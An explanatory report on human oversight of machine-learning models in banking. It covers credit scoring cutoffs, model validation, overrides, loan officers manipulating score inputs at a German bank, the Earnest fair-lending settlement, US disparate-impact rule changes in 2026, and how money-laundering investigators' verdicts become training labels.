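# Human oversight of machine-learning systems in banking

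## Where people work on a bank's models

Banks use statistical models to decide who gets a loan, flag card payments that may be fraudulent and identify customers who may be laundering money. Many of these models now use machine learning, in which a program works out its rules from past cases instead of following rules a person wrote. Human oversight means that people supply the data, test a model before the bank uses it, review some of its outputs, overturn a few and answer for the results.

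One loan application is enough to show where these people sit. Suppose a customer asks a branch for an unsecured loan of $12,000, and the bank scores the request with a model that its own staff built. (The customer and the bank are invented, and so are their figures.)

### The application and its score

A loan officer enters the customer's income, employer and years at the current address. The bank's software adds a report from a credit bureau, a company that collects repayment records from lenders. Errors at this stage carry through to the result. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the US deposit insurer, gives an example in *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter on credit cards in its examiners' manual, in text that dates from March 2007. If a lender does not report a customer's credit limit, the scoring formula may use the customer's highest past balance instead. The customer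 then appears to be close to the limit, and the score falls.

The officer may also have a stake in the answer, since some banks pay loan officers by the volume they bring in. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises US national banks, warns its examiners in *Lending and Loan Portfolio Risk Management* (2026) that officers paid this way may let loan quality slip to meet their targets. Other staff therefore confirm the main figures, including the ratio of the customer's debts to income, before the loan closes. The people who pay out the money typically do not report to lending managers.

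The model then turns the file into a score, a number that ranks the applicant by estimated risk against other applicants. On most scales, a higher number means a safer borrower. Staff have to convert the score into a probability by checking how borrowers with that score behaved, a step known as calibration. In the FDIC's illustration, a bureau's chart predicts one bad account in 20 at a certain score, while the bank sees five in 20. The scores may still rank that bank's borrowers correctly, but the chart's odds are wrong for them.

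Managers choose the cutoff, the score at or above which the bank lends, by weighing the revenue from extra approvals against the extra losses. In the simplest version, let *p* be the probability that a borrower at a given score defaults, *G* the bank's gain on a loan that the borrower repays, and *L* its loss on one that goes bad. Lending at that score is profitable on average if (1 − *p*)*G* is greater than *pL*, which is the same as *p* being less than *G*/(*G* + *L*). With a gain of $600 and a loss of $5,400, the bank breaks even when *p* is 600/6,000, so it would put the cutoff at the score where one borrower in ten defaults. A bank that wants to grow may lower the cutoff without changing the model, and accept the losses.

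Many banks don't apply the cutoff strictly. Some set a band of scores around it and send everyone inside the band to a person. Others use two scores, one from the application and one from the credit bureau, which leaves a grey area of applicants who pass one and fail the other. At the invented bank, the cutoff is 640 and the band runs from 625 to 655, so the customer, who scores 634, is sent to a person.

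### How the model came by its rule

The model learned to score from earlier loans, each described by what the bank knew when it made the decision and labelled "repaid" or "defaulted". Servicing and collections staff create the raw record behind these labels when they log payments, arrears and write-offs. Someone must then decide which loans count as bad. For customers with sound credit histories, the FDIC says this usually means accounts that are 90 days or more overdue or that the bank has written off, but definitions differ from bank to bank. In fraud work the label depends even more on people, because it is often an analyst's verdict on a payment.

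In the traditional method, a developer takes a sample of such loans and looks for the characteristics that separate good from bad. The FDIC's rule of thumb is a sample of at least 1,000 good accounts, 1,000 bad ones and about 750 rejected applicants. Each possible answer on the application earns points, which add up to the score. A machine-learning program starts with a rough formula, then repeatedly predicts the label of each past loan, measures the error, and adjusts the formula's weights to reduce it. The finished formula may combine hundreds of variables in ways that nobody chose individually.

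The 750 rejected applicants are included because a bank records outcomes only for applicants it approved, a gap that researchers call selective labels. If a bank has always rejected people with less than a year in their job, it has no record of how such people repay. Developers of many credit models fill the gap by reject inference, which means making an educated guess about how rejected applicants would have behaved if they had received the money. A bank could instead lend to some of them and wait for the results, but the FDIC considered that too expensive to do just to improve a model.

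Developers also select the data and the method, and they leave out characteristics, such as race, that the law forbids lenders to use. *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, issued with the OCC and the FDIC in April 2026 to replace guidance from 2011, treats the judgement involved in these choices as one factor in how risky a model is. Model risk is the potential for harm, chiefly financial, from decisions that rest on a wrong or misused model. A bank that scores self-employed builders with a model developed on salaried office workers is misusing the model, and so runs model risk even if the model is excellent for office workers.

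A validator checks the design, data and results of the developer's model, normally before the bank first uses it and again later. The validator might find that the developer dropped every loan from a recession year and ask for a new test that includes them. One standard test uses a hold-out sample of past loans that the developer kept out of the training data. The validator scores these loans and checks whether the ones that went bad tend to have low scores. Validators also review the reasoning behind the design and compare the model's forecasts with what borrowers later did.

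Reviewing a model doesn't help if the business can ignore the findings. Supervisors therefore ask for effective challenge, which is critical review by people with the expertise, independence and standing to get a model changed. For example, a validator who shows that a model overrates applicants with very short credit histories needs the power to delay its launch until the developer has dealt with the problem, because the business could ignore a memo.

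Validating a model is harder when the bank needs it urgently or buys it from a vendor. The Federal Reserve accepts that a bank with an urgent business need may use a model before validation is complete, but expects the bank to consider limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. A bank that buys a model may never see the code, because vendors often treat it as a trade secret, but the bank still has to understand the model's design and data well enough to judge it.

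### The decision on the customer

According to the OCC, automated lending systems sort applications into four groups: approve automatically, decline automatically, recommend approval and recommend decline. Staff generally see only the last two. Most decisions on unsecured loans are automatic, and many managers prefer this because manual review costs money. The underwriter, the employee who decides whether an applicant is creditworthy, therefore mostly handles doubtful cases and may never see a clear approval or refusal.

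The underwriter sees a recommendation to decline the customer with 634 points. At this bank a person must approve or refuse every such case before anything happens, which is called human-in-the-loop. With human-on-the-loop, a system acts by itself while a person monitors it and has the authority and the practical ability to step in. A typical example is a program that blocks suspicious card payments within a second while a fraud team watches the number of blocks and can switch a rule off. In *AI and Human Oversight*, Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025) propose matching the arrangement to the risk, with prior review for systems that can do serious harm and monitoring for the rest. They add the term human-in-command for the people who keep ultimate authority over a system and its objectives.

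An underwriter may learn from the file that an applicant's missed payments date from a long illness, and approve the loan even though the model recommended refusing it. This is an override, a staff decision that departs from the model's recommendation. Approving someone below the cutoff is a low-side override, and refusing someone above it is a high-side override. Overrides let staff use information that the model could not take into account, but the FDIC wants banks to use them sparingly. If staff approve many applicants below the cutoff, the repayment odds on which the bank set it no longer hold, and the bank might as well have no cutoff. Frequent exceptions may also mean that the policy is too strict, as the OCC points out about lending policies generally.

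Underwriters can err in the opposite direction through automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it to be wrong. For example, an underwriter might refuse the customer because the screen shows "recommended decline", even though the payslips in the file prove that the officer typed the income incorrectly, and the bank's records would still list a human review.

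### Training, overriding, supervising

Discussions of human oversight often fail to distinguish three activities that change different things. Kandikatla and Radeljić, for example, describe the human in the loop as giving feedback that guides or corrects a system's outputs, which could mean training the model or only overriding an output.

When developers train the model on new or corrected labels, its formula changes, and every later applicant gets a score from the new formula. An override changes only one customer's outcome, so if a person with an identical file applied the next morning, the model would return 634 again. In supervision, people track how the whole system performs and decide whether it should keep running, run within tighter limits or stop.

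The activities do affect each other, with a delay. Because the underwriter approved the loan, the bank will learn whether this customer repays, and the result can become a label in the next round of training. A high-side override removes a label that the bank would otherwise have obtained. Underwriters also pick low-side borrowers for reasons outside the model, so the bank can learn little from their repayment about everyone else who scores 634. This is one way overrides can seriously compromise later validation, as the FDIC cautions.

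A monitoring team supervises the models. Its simplest test is whether default rates rise as scores fall. The team also checks whether today's applicants still resemble the people in the development sample, often using the population stability index. For each band of scores, the team takes the share of applicants now (*a*) and the share at development (*e*), computes (*a* − *e*) × ln(*a*/*e*), and adds up the results. A band that has grown from 10% to 20% of applicants contributes 0.1 × ln 2, or about 0.07. A total near zero means little has changed.

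Such early signals are useful because outcomes come in slowly. FICO scores, the best-known US credit scores, rank people by the likelihood of serious arrears over the following 24 months, so fully checking a forecast takes two years. In the meantime, the team can compare the model with a second model or an outside data source. If the model has deteriorated, the bank can move the cutoff, recalibrate or rebuild the model, or, if it still employs enough underwriters, suspend the model and return to manual underwriting.

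### The three lines of defence

Banks arrange these jobs in three "lines of defence". The Basel Committee, the international body of bank supervisors, sets out the standard version in its *Basel Consolidated Guidelines* (2026). The first line is the business itself, which takes the risk and has to manage it. The second is risk management and compliance, which measure and monitor that risk independently of the business. The third is internal audit, which assures the board that the other two are doing their work.

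The loan officer and the underwriter belong to the first line, as do the developers in many banks. Validators usually sit in the second. Often the business produces the monitoring reports and risk management questions them. Auditors check whether the validators did what bank policy requires, rather than validating the model again. They also check whether anyone followed up on the findings, and whether the file on the $12,000 loan gives a reason for the override and names someone with the authority to grant it.

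How strictly a bank must separate these groups is debatable. The OCC's *Internal and External Audits* (2016) places the second line in a function separate from the units that create the risk. The Federal Reserve also wants reviewers to be independent enough to stay objective, but it holds that the quality of validation depends on how rigorous the review is, not on how the bank is organised. A small bank may have only one or two people who understand the model, which makes full separation hard.

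One person above the three lines is responsible for the whole framework. In *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, expects firms that use their own models to calculate regulatory capital to give a senior manager this role. According to a legal commentary on JD Supra, that manager must make sure the firm carries out its plans for fixing shortcomings. The board may delegate tasks to its committees under the Basel Committee's principles, but it keeps ultimate responsibility.

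### An older structure under strain

Banks had most of these controls long before machine learning. Anyone who can both approve a loan and pay it out may be tempted to abuse that power, and the OCC notes that banks have suffered losses that separating duties could have prevented. When lenders adopted scoring, supervisors extended similar checks to the scorecards. The OCC's *Credit Card Lending* (1996) had a section on scoring models, and by 2007 the FDIC was telling examiners to look for independent validation, records of overrides and regular comparison of forecasts with results.

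Those checks suited a model that stayed the same for years and was short enough to fit on a page. A validator could read a scorecard line by line and ask why renting a home lowered an applicant's score by 15 points, but they cannot read a machine-learning model with hundreds of interacting variables this way. For some models, the Federal Reserve now considers measures of interpretability or comparison with other models more practical than a review of the underlying theory. When a bank retrains a model often, it may also have replaced the version the validator tested by the time the validation report reaches a committee.

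More complex models also make it harder for underwriters to disagree with a score. With a scorecard, an underwriter could see which answers had lost the customer points and judge whether they should have. A more complex model may provide only a score and a short list of generated reasons. AI agents, which take a series of actions in other systems, leave even less room for case-by-case review, and the US agencies excluded them from the April 2026 guidance. Singapore's central bank issued broader guidelines in October 2026, covering all forms of AI in all financial institutions. Digital Policy Alert's policy-tracker entry, *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, lists October 2027 as the start of the oversight duties and October 2028 for controls over a model's life cycle.

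## Data supplied by staff at a German bank and at Earnest

Validators and monitoring teams rely on records that other staff created. If a loan officer enters a false figure or an underwriter decides inconsistently, the error goes into the bank's data, and developers may train the next model on it. Loan officers at a German bank changed the inputs to a score until applicants passed. The Massachusetts attorney general alleged that Earnest, a US student lender, designed a model to copy arbitrary decisions about earlier applicants.

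### Repeated scoring at a German bank

Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2013), in *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, examined 242,011 consumer loan applications made at one bank between May 2008 and June 2010. They describe it only as a major European bank, but it used a score from Schufa, the German credit bureau. The bank had more than 1,000 branches, and 5,634 loan officers handled the applications, 116,969 of which became loans. The researchers could follow repayments until May 2011.

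The bank rated every applicant from 1 (safest) to 24 (riskiest) by combining five partial scores. One came from Schufa, one from personal details such as age and sex, and two from the customer's existing account and loans at the bank, if any. The fifth, the financial score, used income, costs, assets and debts. The estimated probability of default was 1/(1 + exp(*α* + *s*₁ + … + *s*₅)), where *s*₁ to *s*₅ were the partial scores and *α* was a constant, so a higher partial score meant a safer applicant. Although this was a conventional scorecard rather than a machine-learning model, the weakness the researchers found was in the inputs, and a machine-learning model given the same typed figures would share it.

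Officers could not override the result. If the rating was worse than the cutoff, the system rejected the application, and the officer could not add softer information in the customer's favour. But the officer could change an input and request a new rating, which Berg and colleagues call a scoring trial. They counted 442,255 trials, an average of 1.83 per application, including 69 for one application.

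Officers had good reason to try again. Their bonus, which could reach 25% of their fixed salary, depended on the volume and terms of their loans but not on whether customers repaid. Improving a rating by one notch raised the fee for a loan slightly, but the average fee was about 20 times that gain, so officers benefited mainly from getting the applicant past the cutoff. Managers ranked the officers against each other at least once a week. After the loan was made, a different unit took it over.

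The pressure grew on 1 January 2009, when management responded to the financial crisis by tightening the cutoff from 14 to 11. Sales targets stayed the same, so officers had to sell as much as before to fewer eligible customers. One application for a €4,000 loan, from 4 May 2009, went through five trials in 13 minutes:

| Time | Monthly income | Debts | Rating | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4:03:24 pm | €1,900 | €23,000 | 12 | System rejects |
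| 4:14:28 pm | €1,950 | €23,000 | 12 | System rejects |
| 4:15:00 pm | €1,950 | €10,000 | 11 | Officer rejects |
| 4:15:31 pm | €1,950 | €19,000 | 12 | System rejects |
| 4:16:23 pm | €1,950 | €10,000 | 11 | Officer accepts |

The officer corrected the debts to €19,000, saw the application fail, and changed them back to €10,000. Berg and colleagues therefore rule out an innocent correction in this case.

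Across the whole sample, the extra trials shifted with the cutoff. Before 2009, applications with a first rating of 12 passed, and officers ran an average of 1.93 trials on each. After the cutoff changed, the same rating failed, and the average rose to 2.76. The number of trials barely changed for first ratings of 1 to 11 and fell for ratings of 15 or worse, which were now further from the cutoff.

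Among applications that failed at the first trial, 15.8% had a passing rating by the last. Some of these improvements presumably came from honest corrections. Nearly all the improvement was in the financial score, which depends on figures the officer enters. The Schufa score and the scores from the customer's history at the bank hardly changed.

### Corrections or manipulation

Berg and colleagues used defaults to separate honest corrections from manipulation. If officers had only been fixing typing errors, borrowers with many trials should have repaid about as well as others with the same final rating. Before 2009, 12.15% of loans with a final rating of 14 and more than two trials defaulted within a year, compared with 7.09% of those with one or two trials. After the cutoff moved, the gap appeared at a rating of 11 instead, with default rates of 10.11% and 7.83%. At safer ratings, the number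 of trials made no consistent difference.

For the bank as a whole, the default rate was 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points higher when the number of trials was one standard deviation higher. This is a relative increase of 12–16% on the average rate of 2.49%.

Loans also defaulted more often when the officer had run the trials in quick succession, or had reduced the customer's recorded debts or living costs. Increases in income or assets had no such effect. Berg and colleagues explain that an officer needs documents to add income but can simply leave out a debt. Their evidence for manipulation is strong because the extra trials and the extra defaults both moved with the cutoff, although it can't show which individual changes were dishonest.

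*Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (2020), the published version of the study, estimates that the incentives lowered the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points. Manipulation was widespread, and officers with poor sales did more of it towards the end of the year.

### Controls that could have caught it

The German bank's official systems deleted every trial except the last, but one risk-management system kept them all. Officers generally did not know this, and the risk staff had rarely used the data.

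The bank's main control was to check documents, such as salary certificates, for a random sample of loans. Nobody checked each loan before the bank granted it. A salary certificate can expose an inflated income but is little help in finding a debt the officer left out.

The trial log would have been more useful. Risk staff could search it for applications that crossed the cutoff minutes after someone lowered the recorded debts, and have a second person confirm the figures before the bank pays out. They could also compare default rates by number of trials, as the researchers did, and look for officers whose applicants often pass on a late attempt. Berg and colleagues conclude that banks must either remove the skewed incentives or have robust procedures to detect false entries.

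Deleting the trials also damages the data for later models. A developer who used the official records would find a debt of €10,000 for the customer in the table. If enough borrowers with understated debts defaulted, a new model would underestimate how much low debt reduces the risk of default, and would give worse scores to applicants who truly owed little.

### The allegations against Earnest

At the German bank, staff corrupted the data describing the applicant. The Earnest case mainly concerns the decisions staff made and the rules they chose. In July 2025, the attorney general's office announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest (*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). Earnest denies the allegations and denies breaking any law. It settled to avoid the uncertainty of litigation, so no court has tested the claims.

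The *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the Massachusetts Attorney General's settlement with Earnest, describes how the company combined models with human judgement. A model recommended whether to lend and at what interest rate. Under the written policy, only a senior credit officer or a credit committee could approve an exception, but in practice, until 2018, underwriters could override the model on both approval and interest rate.

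Earnest allegedly had no written policy for making these exceptions and did not routinely record them. Underwriters worked from a five-page list of factors with no instructions for weighing them. They could, for example, offer better terms to someone who worked at a top law firm, on the theory that some careers predict high income. An applicant could be approved because of a single adjustment of this kind. In internal messages, staff discussed individual underwriters' biases and worried that colleagues were misapplying adjustments. Some applicants with similar finances received different outcomes.

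The attorney general alleged that human discretion entered Earnest's models in two ways. The model for refinancing student loans began as a scorecard, and people chose its variables and weights because they expected them to predict default. The attorney general alleged that these choices were arbitrary and that Earnest had no firm procedure for checking whether the variables did predict default. Earnest began offering new student loans in 2019 and allegedly designed the model for them, "in part or in whole", to replicate the refinancing decisions. If so, inconsistent decisions about refinancing customers became the standard for customers seeking new loans.

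One of the chosen variables was the Cohort Default Rate, the average rate at which borrowers from a particular college default. The US Department of Education publishes this rate, and Earnest used it in the refinancing model until September 2017. The attorney general alleged that it made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely to lose points than white applicants, but the settlement gives no figures for the difference.

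Earnest also used "knockout rules", which reject an applicant automatically. Until June 2023, one of them rejected anyone who was neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident with a green card. Earnest applied this rule before applicants had submitted a full application, so an underwriter would never have seen them, and it did not assess their ability to repay. The attorney general treated the rule as a risk of discrimination by national origin.

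US federal law requires lenders to tell rejected applicants the specific reasons. Earnest's employees chose one to three reasons from a drop-down menu, but versions of the menu left out educational variables that the models used. An employee who could not find the true reason would choose another from the list. Earnest later used a model to generate reasons automatically, but it sometimes failed to produce a specific one, and the application then went to an employee. This employee was nominally a check on the system, but had to work out why the model had rejected the customer without being able to see how it had reached the result.

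The attorney general also alleged that Earnest had not tested its models for unequal effects. The company's policy required staff to certify to the compliance officer that each new lending criterion met its fair-lending rules, but the officer never received a certificate.

### What Earnest agreed to do

Earnest must set up an internal team, with a named chair, to oversee its algorithms, and give employees a way to report suspected bias without repercussions. It must test its models and knockout rules for fair lending every year, and again after events such as a model update or a credible complaint from an employee.

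At least once a year, Earnest must also update an inventory of its lending models. For each one, the inventory has to include:

- the algorithm used to train it
- the data used to train and test it
- its parameters
- the dates on which it was in use
- the results of its fair-lending tests.

For each application, Earnest must keep the inputs, the model's prediction, a record of how staff or systems used that prediction, the decision and any price offered. If the customer took the loan, Earnest must add the repayment history. These records would let a reviewer distinguish the model's recommendation from the underwriter's actions and compare both with what the borrower later did. The German bank's official records held only the last version of the inputs, so they did not allow this kind of reconstruction.

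Similar terms apply to human decisions. Earnest must train its underwriters in fair-lending law, control their overrides, review their decisions annually and keep records of them for at least four years. It must also have methods to ensure that it uses interpretable models for refusal notices and can check the accuracy of every reason the notices give.

Earnest may no longer use the Cohort Default Rate or a college's rank as model inputs, and it must drop the immigration rule. It must review its own compliance within 180 days, correct any problems, and then report to the attorney general, with further reports each year for three years. Earnest does not have to hire an outside reviewer, so the attorney general relies largely on the firm's own account but can request the underlying data.

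### Approvals and repayments as training labels

A model trained on past approvals predicts what an underwriter would decide, while one trained on repayment data predicts whether a borrower will pay. Staff may call either model's output a credit score, and the difference is easy to miss when the underwriters were good at their job.

Suppose two groups of people, A and B, apply for the same loan, and 90% of each group would repay. Underwriters approve 80% of group A and 60% of group B. (These figures are invented.) A developer labels each application "approved" or "refused" and trains a model on the labels. The developer leaves out group membership, but the file includes each applicant's college, and no college has applicants from both groups. If nothing else in the file helps to predict the decision, the model will give everyone in group A an 80% chance of approval and everyone in group B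 60%.

The result then depends on the cutoff. If managers set it at 70%, the lender accepts all of group A and refuses all of group B, a much wider gap than in the underwriters' own decisions. If they set it at 50%, the lender accepts everyone. A hold-out test might not expose the problem, because the same underwriters labelled the hold-out sample, so the test measures agreement with them.

Now suppose the developer uses repayment instead. The lender has outcomes for 1,400 loans. If approved borrowers repay at the same rate as everyone else, 720 of the 800 in group A and 540 of the 600 in group B repay, which is 90% of each group. The model therefore treats the groups alike, even though the underwriters did not.

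Repayment is still an imperfect label. The 600 people whom the underwriters refused have no repayment outcome, a problem known as selective labels. The underwriters may also have held group B to a higher standard and accepted only its safest applicants. In that case, more than 90% of group B's borrowers would repay, and the model would overestimate how often the rest of the group would repay.

Developers may nevertheless prefer to train on human decisions. A decision is available at once and exists for every applicant, while repayment takes months or years to observe. In business lending, defaults may also be too rare to provide many examples.

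Harding and Vasconcelos (2022), in *Managers versus Machines*, deliberately trained models on human judgements. They used 37,449 ratings of 4,414 business customers at a large US bank from 2010 to 2018. A scorecard first rated each borrower from 1 (low risk) to 15 (high risk), and a manager then set the final rating. Managers changed many of the scorecard's ratings, more often towards higher risk. Among loans the scorecard rated 9, for example, they left 7,671 unchanged, moved 3,133 to 10 or 11, and 1,304 to 7 or 8.

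The researchers gave their models the scorecard rating, the company's accounts and the bank's own assessments of matters such as the quality of the company's management. The best models reproduced the managers' final ratings with more than 95% accuracy. When the researchers removed the scorecard rating, the models still relied heavily on the financial figures and in effect rebuilt part of the scorecard.

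This shows that a model can closely copy experienced staff, but not that the staff were right. Harding and Vasconcelos set aside whether the loans defaulted, partly because their data included only 359 defaults. They also argue that a bank may have goals other than avoiding default, such as helping minority-owned businesses, so a manager who departs from the scorecard is not necessarily making a mistake. However, the ratings varied partly with which manager gave them, so a lender that trained a model on them would risk building in individual managers' habits.

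The US bank had a safeguard that the German bank lacked. Loan officers found the customers, but separate managers set the final ratings, and the bank judged those managers by how much risk they took on. The managers could still change a company's balance-sheet figures before the scorecard ran, for instance by substituting the bank's own valuation of a property. The researchers' data did not include those changes.

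### US rules in late 2026

Even if a model is trained on repayment data, a lender might not be allowed to use every variable in it. The Cohort Default Rate measures repayment, but a graduate who would pay in full loses points because other people from the same college did not. US law has dealt with such variables through the doctrine of disparate impact, under which a neutral criterion can be illegal if it disproportionately harms a protected group and has no legitimate business justification, even without proof that the lender meant to discriminate.

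The Equal Credit Opportunity Act is the relevant law for most consumer credit. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer lending, implements it through Regulation B. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, writes in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* that the regulation had referred since 1977 to an "effects test" that Congress intended for credit. In April 2025 an executive order directed federal agencies to stop using disparate impact.

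The CFPB published its new rule on 22 April 2026, and the rule took effect on 21 July. It removes the effects test and states that the Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability. The bureau received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, but adopted the rule as proposed, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*. The bureau had already stopped looking for disparate impact in its supervision and enforcement and now seeks direct evidence of intentional discrimination, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate-impact liability in August, as Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.

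The change matters most for unsecured loans, credit cards, car finance and some small-business credit. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) notes that mortgage lenders still face disparate-impact claims under a separate law, the Fair Housing Act, and that state laws continue to apply. New Jersey has adopted its own disparate-impact rule, which the Mortgage Bankers Association asked a federal court to strike down in September 2026. The association argued that the rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

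The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleged that Earnest's use of the Cohort Default Rate violated the federal Act and was also an unfair and deceptive practice under the state's consumer protection law. The new federal rule weakens only the first claim, so a similar case would be harder to bring on federal grounds but still possible under state law.

Courts may overturn the CFPB's rule. The National Urban League, a civil rights organisation, and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued the agency on 29 October 2026 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). This was the second suit against the changes, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. The CFPB argues that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, unlike the Fair Housing Act, does not permit tests based on effects. The law firm Greenberg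 Traurig writes in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* that it is unclear whether courts will agree.

The rule's three major changes concern disparate impact, statements that discourage applicants, and special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. Refusal notices are not among them. Both the Act and Regulation B require lenders to give specific reasons for a refusal. A lender would still be breaking federal law if its staff picked a false reason because the menu lacked the true one, whether or not its model treats groups unequally.

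## How money-laundering investigators label training data

Earnest could have trained its models on repayments instead of underwriters' decisions. But banks rarely find out which customers were laundering money, so they train their models to detect it mainly on their own investigators' verdicts. Spar Nord, a Danish bank with about 440,000 clients, is a well-documented example. Rasmus Jensen worked there while researching the subject at Aarhus University with Alexandros Iosifidis.

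### From deposit to label

Suppose a café owner deposits €12,000 in cash. The bank's monitoring system checks the deposit after it has gone through, often against fixed rules. *AI Machine learning in transaction monitoring*, an August 2026 white paper from the Dutch Banking Association, gives the example of a rule that flags any cash deposit above €10,000. The café owner's deposit would trigger an alert under this rule.

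An employee first compares the deposit with what the bank knows about the customer. If the café pays in similar sums every August, the employee can dismiss the alert within minutes. Otherwise an investigator goes through the account's history, looks at who sent and received the money, and may ask the owner for invoices. If the investigator cannot reasonably rule out laundering, the bank must file a report with the financial intelligence unit, the national authority that collects such reports. The unit's staff add information from other sources and pass the cases they find suspicious to law enforcement.

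The bank records the investigator's verdict on each alert as "reported" or "dismissed". When developers build the next model, they label the transactions that came before each alert with that verdict and train the model to predict it.

Investigators dismiss most alerts. Jensen and Iosifidis (2022) cite a false-positive rate of over 98% in *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning*. At one large Danish bank, only about 5% of the alarms in 2019 led to a report, according to Danmarks Nationalbank's *Data-driven effort strengthens the fight against money laundering*. Even Jyske Bank, a mid-sized bank, has more than 1,000 alarms a month to review, according to its *Automated transaction monitoring*.

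### Why a report is not proof

A report records a suspicion that the bank could not dispel. The authorities decide separately whether the money came from crime, and Jensen and Iosifidis note that banks generally receive little feedback on their reports. Wrong dismissals are even harder to discover because laundering has no direct victim who would complain, unlike card fraud, where a cardholder who sees a strange payment calls the bank.

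Developers also have to choose which of the bank's decisions to use as the label. The Dutch Banking Association lists three that banks use: an internal escalation, a filed report, and the bank's decision to drop the customer. It considers none of them a gold standard. A label from a later stage is not necessarily more accurate, since a bank might drop a customer simply for not answering its questions.

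The choice can reverse a label. Jensen and Iosifidis describe a data set from a Norwegian bank with four groups of transactions:

| What the bank did | Transactions |
|---|---|
| Never flagged | 16,192 |
| Flagged, dismissed after a brief look | 14,932 |
| Flagged, investigated thoroughly, dismissed | 1,260 |
| Flagged and reported | 750 |

The researchers who built that model mostly treated only the 750 reported transactions as illicit. *Self-Organising Map Based Framework for Investigating Accounts Suspected of Money Laundering*, a study of data from the Norwegian group DNB, instead counts every thoroughly investigated transaction as suspicious, whether or not the bank reported it. Under that definition, the table would contain 2,010 suspicious transactions. Neither definition depends on whether anyone laundered money, and the DNB researchers note that they did not have the authorities'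 findings.

### The Spar Nord experiment

*A synthetic data set to benchmark anti-money laundering methods* (Jensen, Ferwerda and colleagues, 2023) uses 20,000 alerts that Spar Nord raised on private customers in 2020 and 2021. Each alert's label records whether the bank reported or dismissed it. For each alert, the researchers collected all the customer's transactions from the previous 365 days and sorted them by direction (in or out) and type (card, cash, international or wire). They then calculated seven figures for each of the eight combinations, such as the number of transactions, their total and the largest amount, which gave the models 56 inputs per alert.

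The researchers trained six kinds of model on the alerts from 2020 and tested them on those from 2021. They measured the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen reported alert above a randomly chosen dismissed one. Guessing gives 50%. Gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, did best with 75.6%. Logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs, reached 74.8%, a small neural network 66.5%, and a single decision tree 56.4%.

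A model with an AUC of 75% could help staff decide which alerts to open first, but it would put about one pair in four in the wrong order. The researchers used default settings for all the models, so tuning might improve them. The models also lacked information that an investigator can consider, such as a customer's job or explanation. Some errors may come from the verdicts, if investigators treated similar customers differently. The AUC cannot separate these causes, because it only measures agreement with the bank's staff.

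The result may also slightly overstate the model's performance. Some customers had several alerts, and a little over 300 had more than four. Because the researchers split the data by date, a customer could appear in both years, and a December alert and a January alert could be based on much the same transactions. The Dutch Banking Association advises developers to keep all of a client's records on one side of the split, so that the model does not learn one person's habits.

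Spar Nord would not release its customers' data, so the researchers published an artificial version with 20,000 alerts and more than 16 million transactions. Models trained on it did worse on the real alerts, where the best AUC was 64.5%. Both versions leave out customers who never raised an alert. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that this may bias the data but argue that the alternative is to include customers without labels.

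### Accounts that nobody investigated

Labelling only the accounts that raise alerts can make a poor detection system look perfect. In a hypothetical bank with 100,000 accounts, 1,000 raise an alert. Investigators review them all, correctly reporting 50 for money laundering and clearing the rest. Of the 99,000 accounts that nobody reviews, 0.1%, or 99, are also laundering money. The system has therefore missed 99 of the 149 laundering accounts, but the labels include only the 50 it caught.

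| | Accounts | Laundering | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 1,000 | 50 | 50 |
| No alert | 99,000 | 99 | 0 |
| Total | 100,000 | 149 | 50 |

Recall is the share of laundering accounts that the system catches. The system caught 50 of 149, so its true recall is about 34%, but it appears to be 100% because the bank knows about only those 50.

A model trained only on the 1,000 alerts can still find laundering elsewhere, but Jensen and Iosifidis show that this requires two assumptions. Let *x* be what the model knows about a customer, *y* = 1 mean that the customer should be reported, and *s* = 1 mean that the old system raised an alert. The first assumption is:

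P(*y* = 1 | *x*) = P(*y* = 1 | *x*, *s* = 1)

The first assumption is that, among customers with the same model inputs, those with an alert are no more likely to be laundering money than those without. This fails if alerts depend on information missing from those inputs, such as a tip from a branch. The second assumption is that every kind of customer who might be laundering money has some chance of raising an alert. If the old rules didn't cover a type of payment, the bank has no labelled examples of people who laundered money that way.

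Developers can instead add accounts without alerts to the training data and label them innocent. In the Norwegian study, including the 16,192 never-flagged transactions improved the model. If 0.1% of them were laundering, only about 16 labels would be wrong. But these would be the cases the old system missed, and the new model would be trained to treat them as normal.

### Sampling below the alert threshold

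To find out what it misses, the bank has to investigate some accounts that raised no alert. Sampling them at random takes a lot of work. If 0.1% of these accounts are involved in money laundering, investigators would have to review 1,000 of them, the same as the bank's total number of alerts, to find one case on average. Even then, they would have a 37% chance of finding none. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, they would need to review about 3,000.

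Estimating the rate of missed cases takes far more work. For a true rate *p* and a sample of *n* accounts, the 95% margin of error is roughly 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Suppose the true rate is 0.1% and the bank will accept a margin of 0.05 percentage points. It then needs to sample about 15,400 accounts, or 13,300 after a correction for sampling a large part of a finite group. If the sample showed a rate of 0.1%, the bank could estimate only that it had missed between about 50 and 150 cases, and that its true recall was between 25% and 50%.

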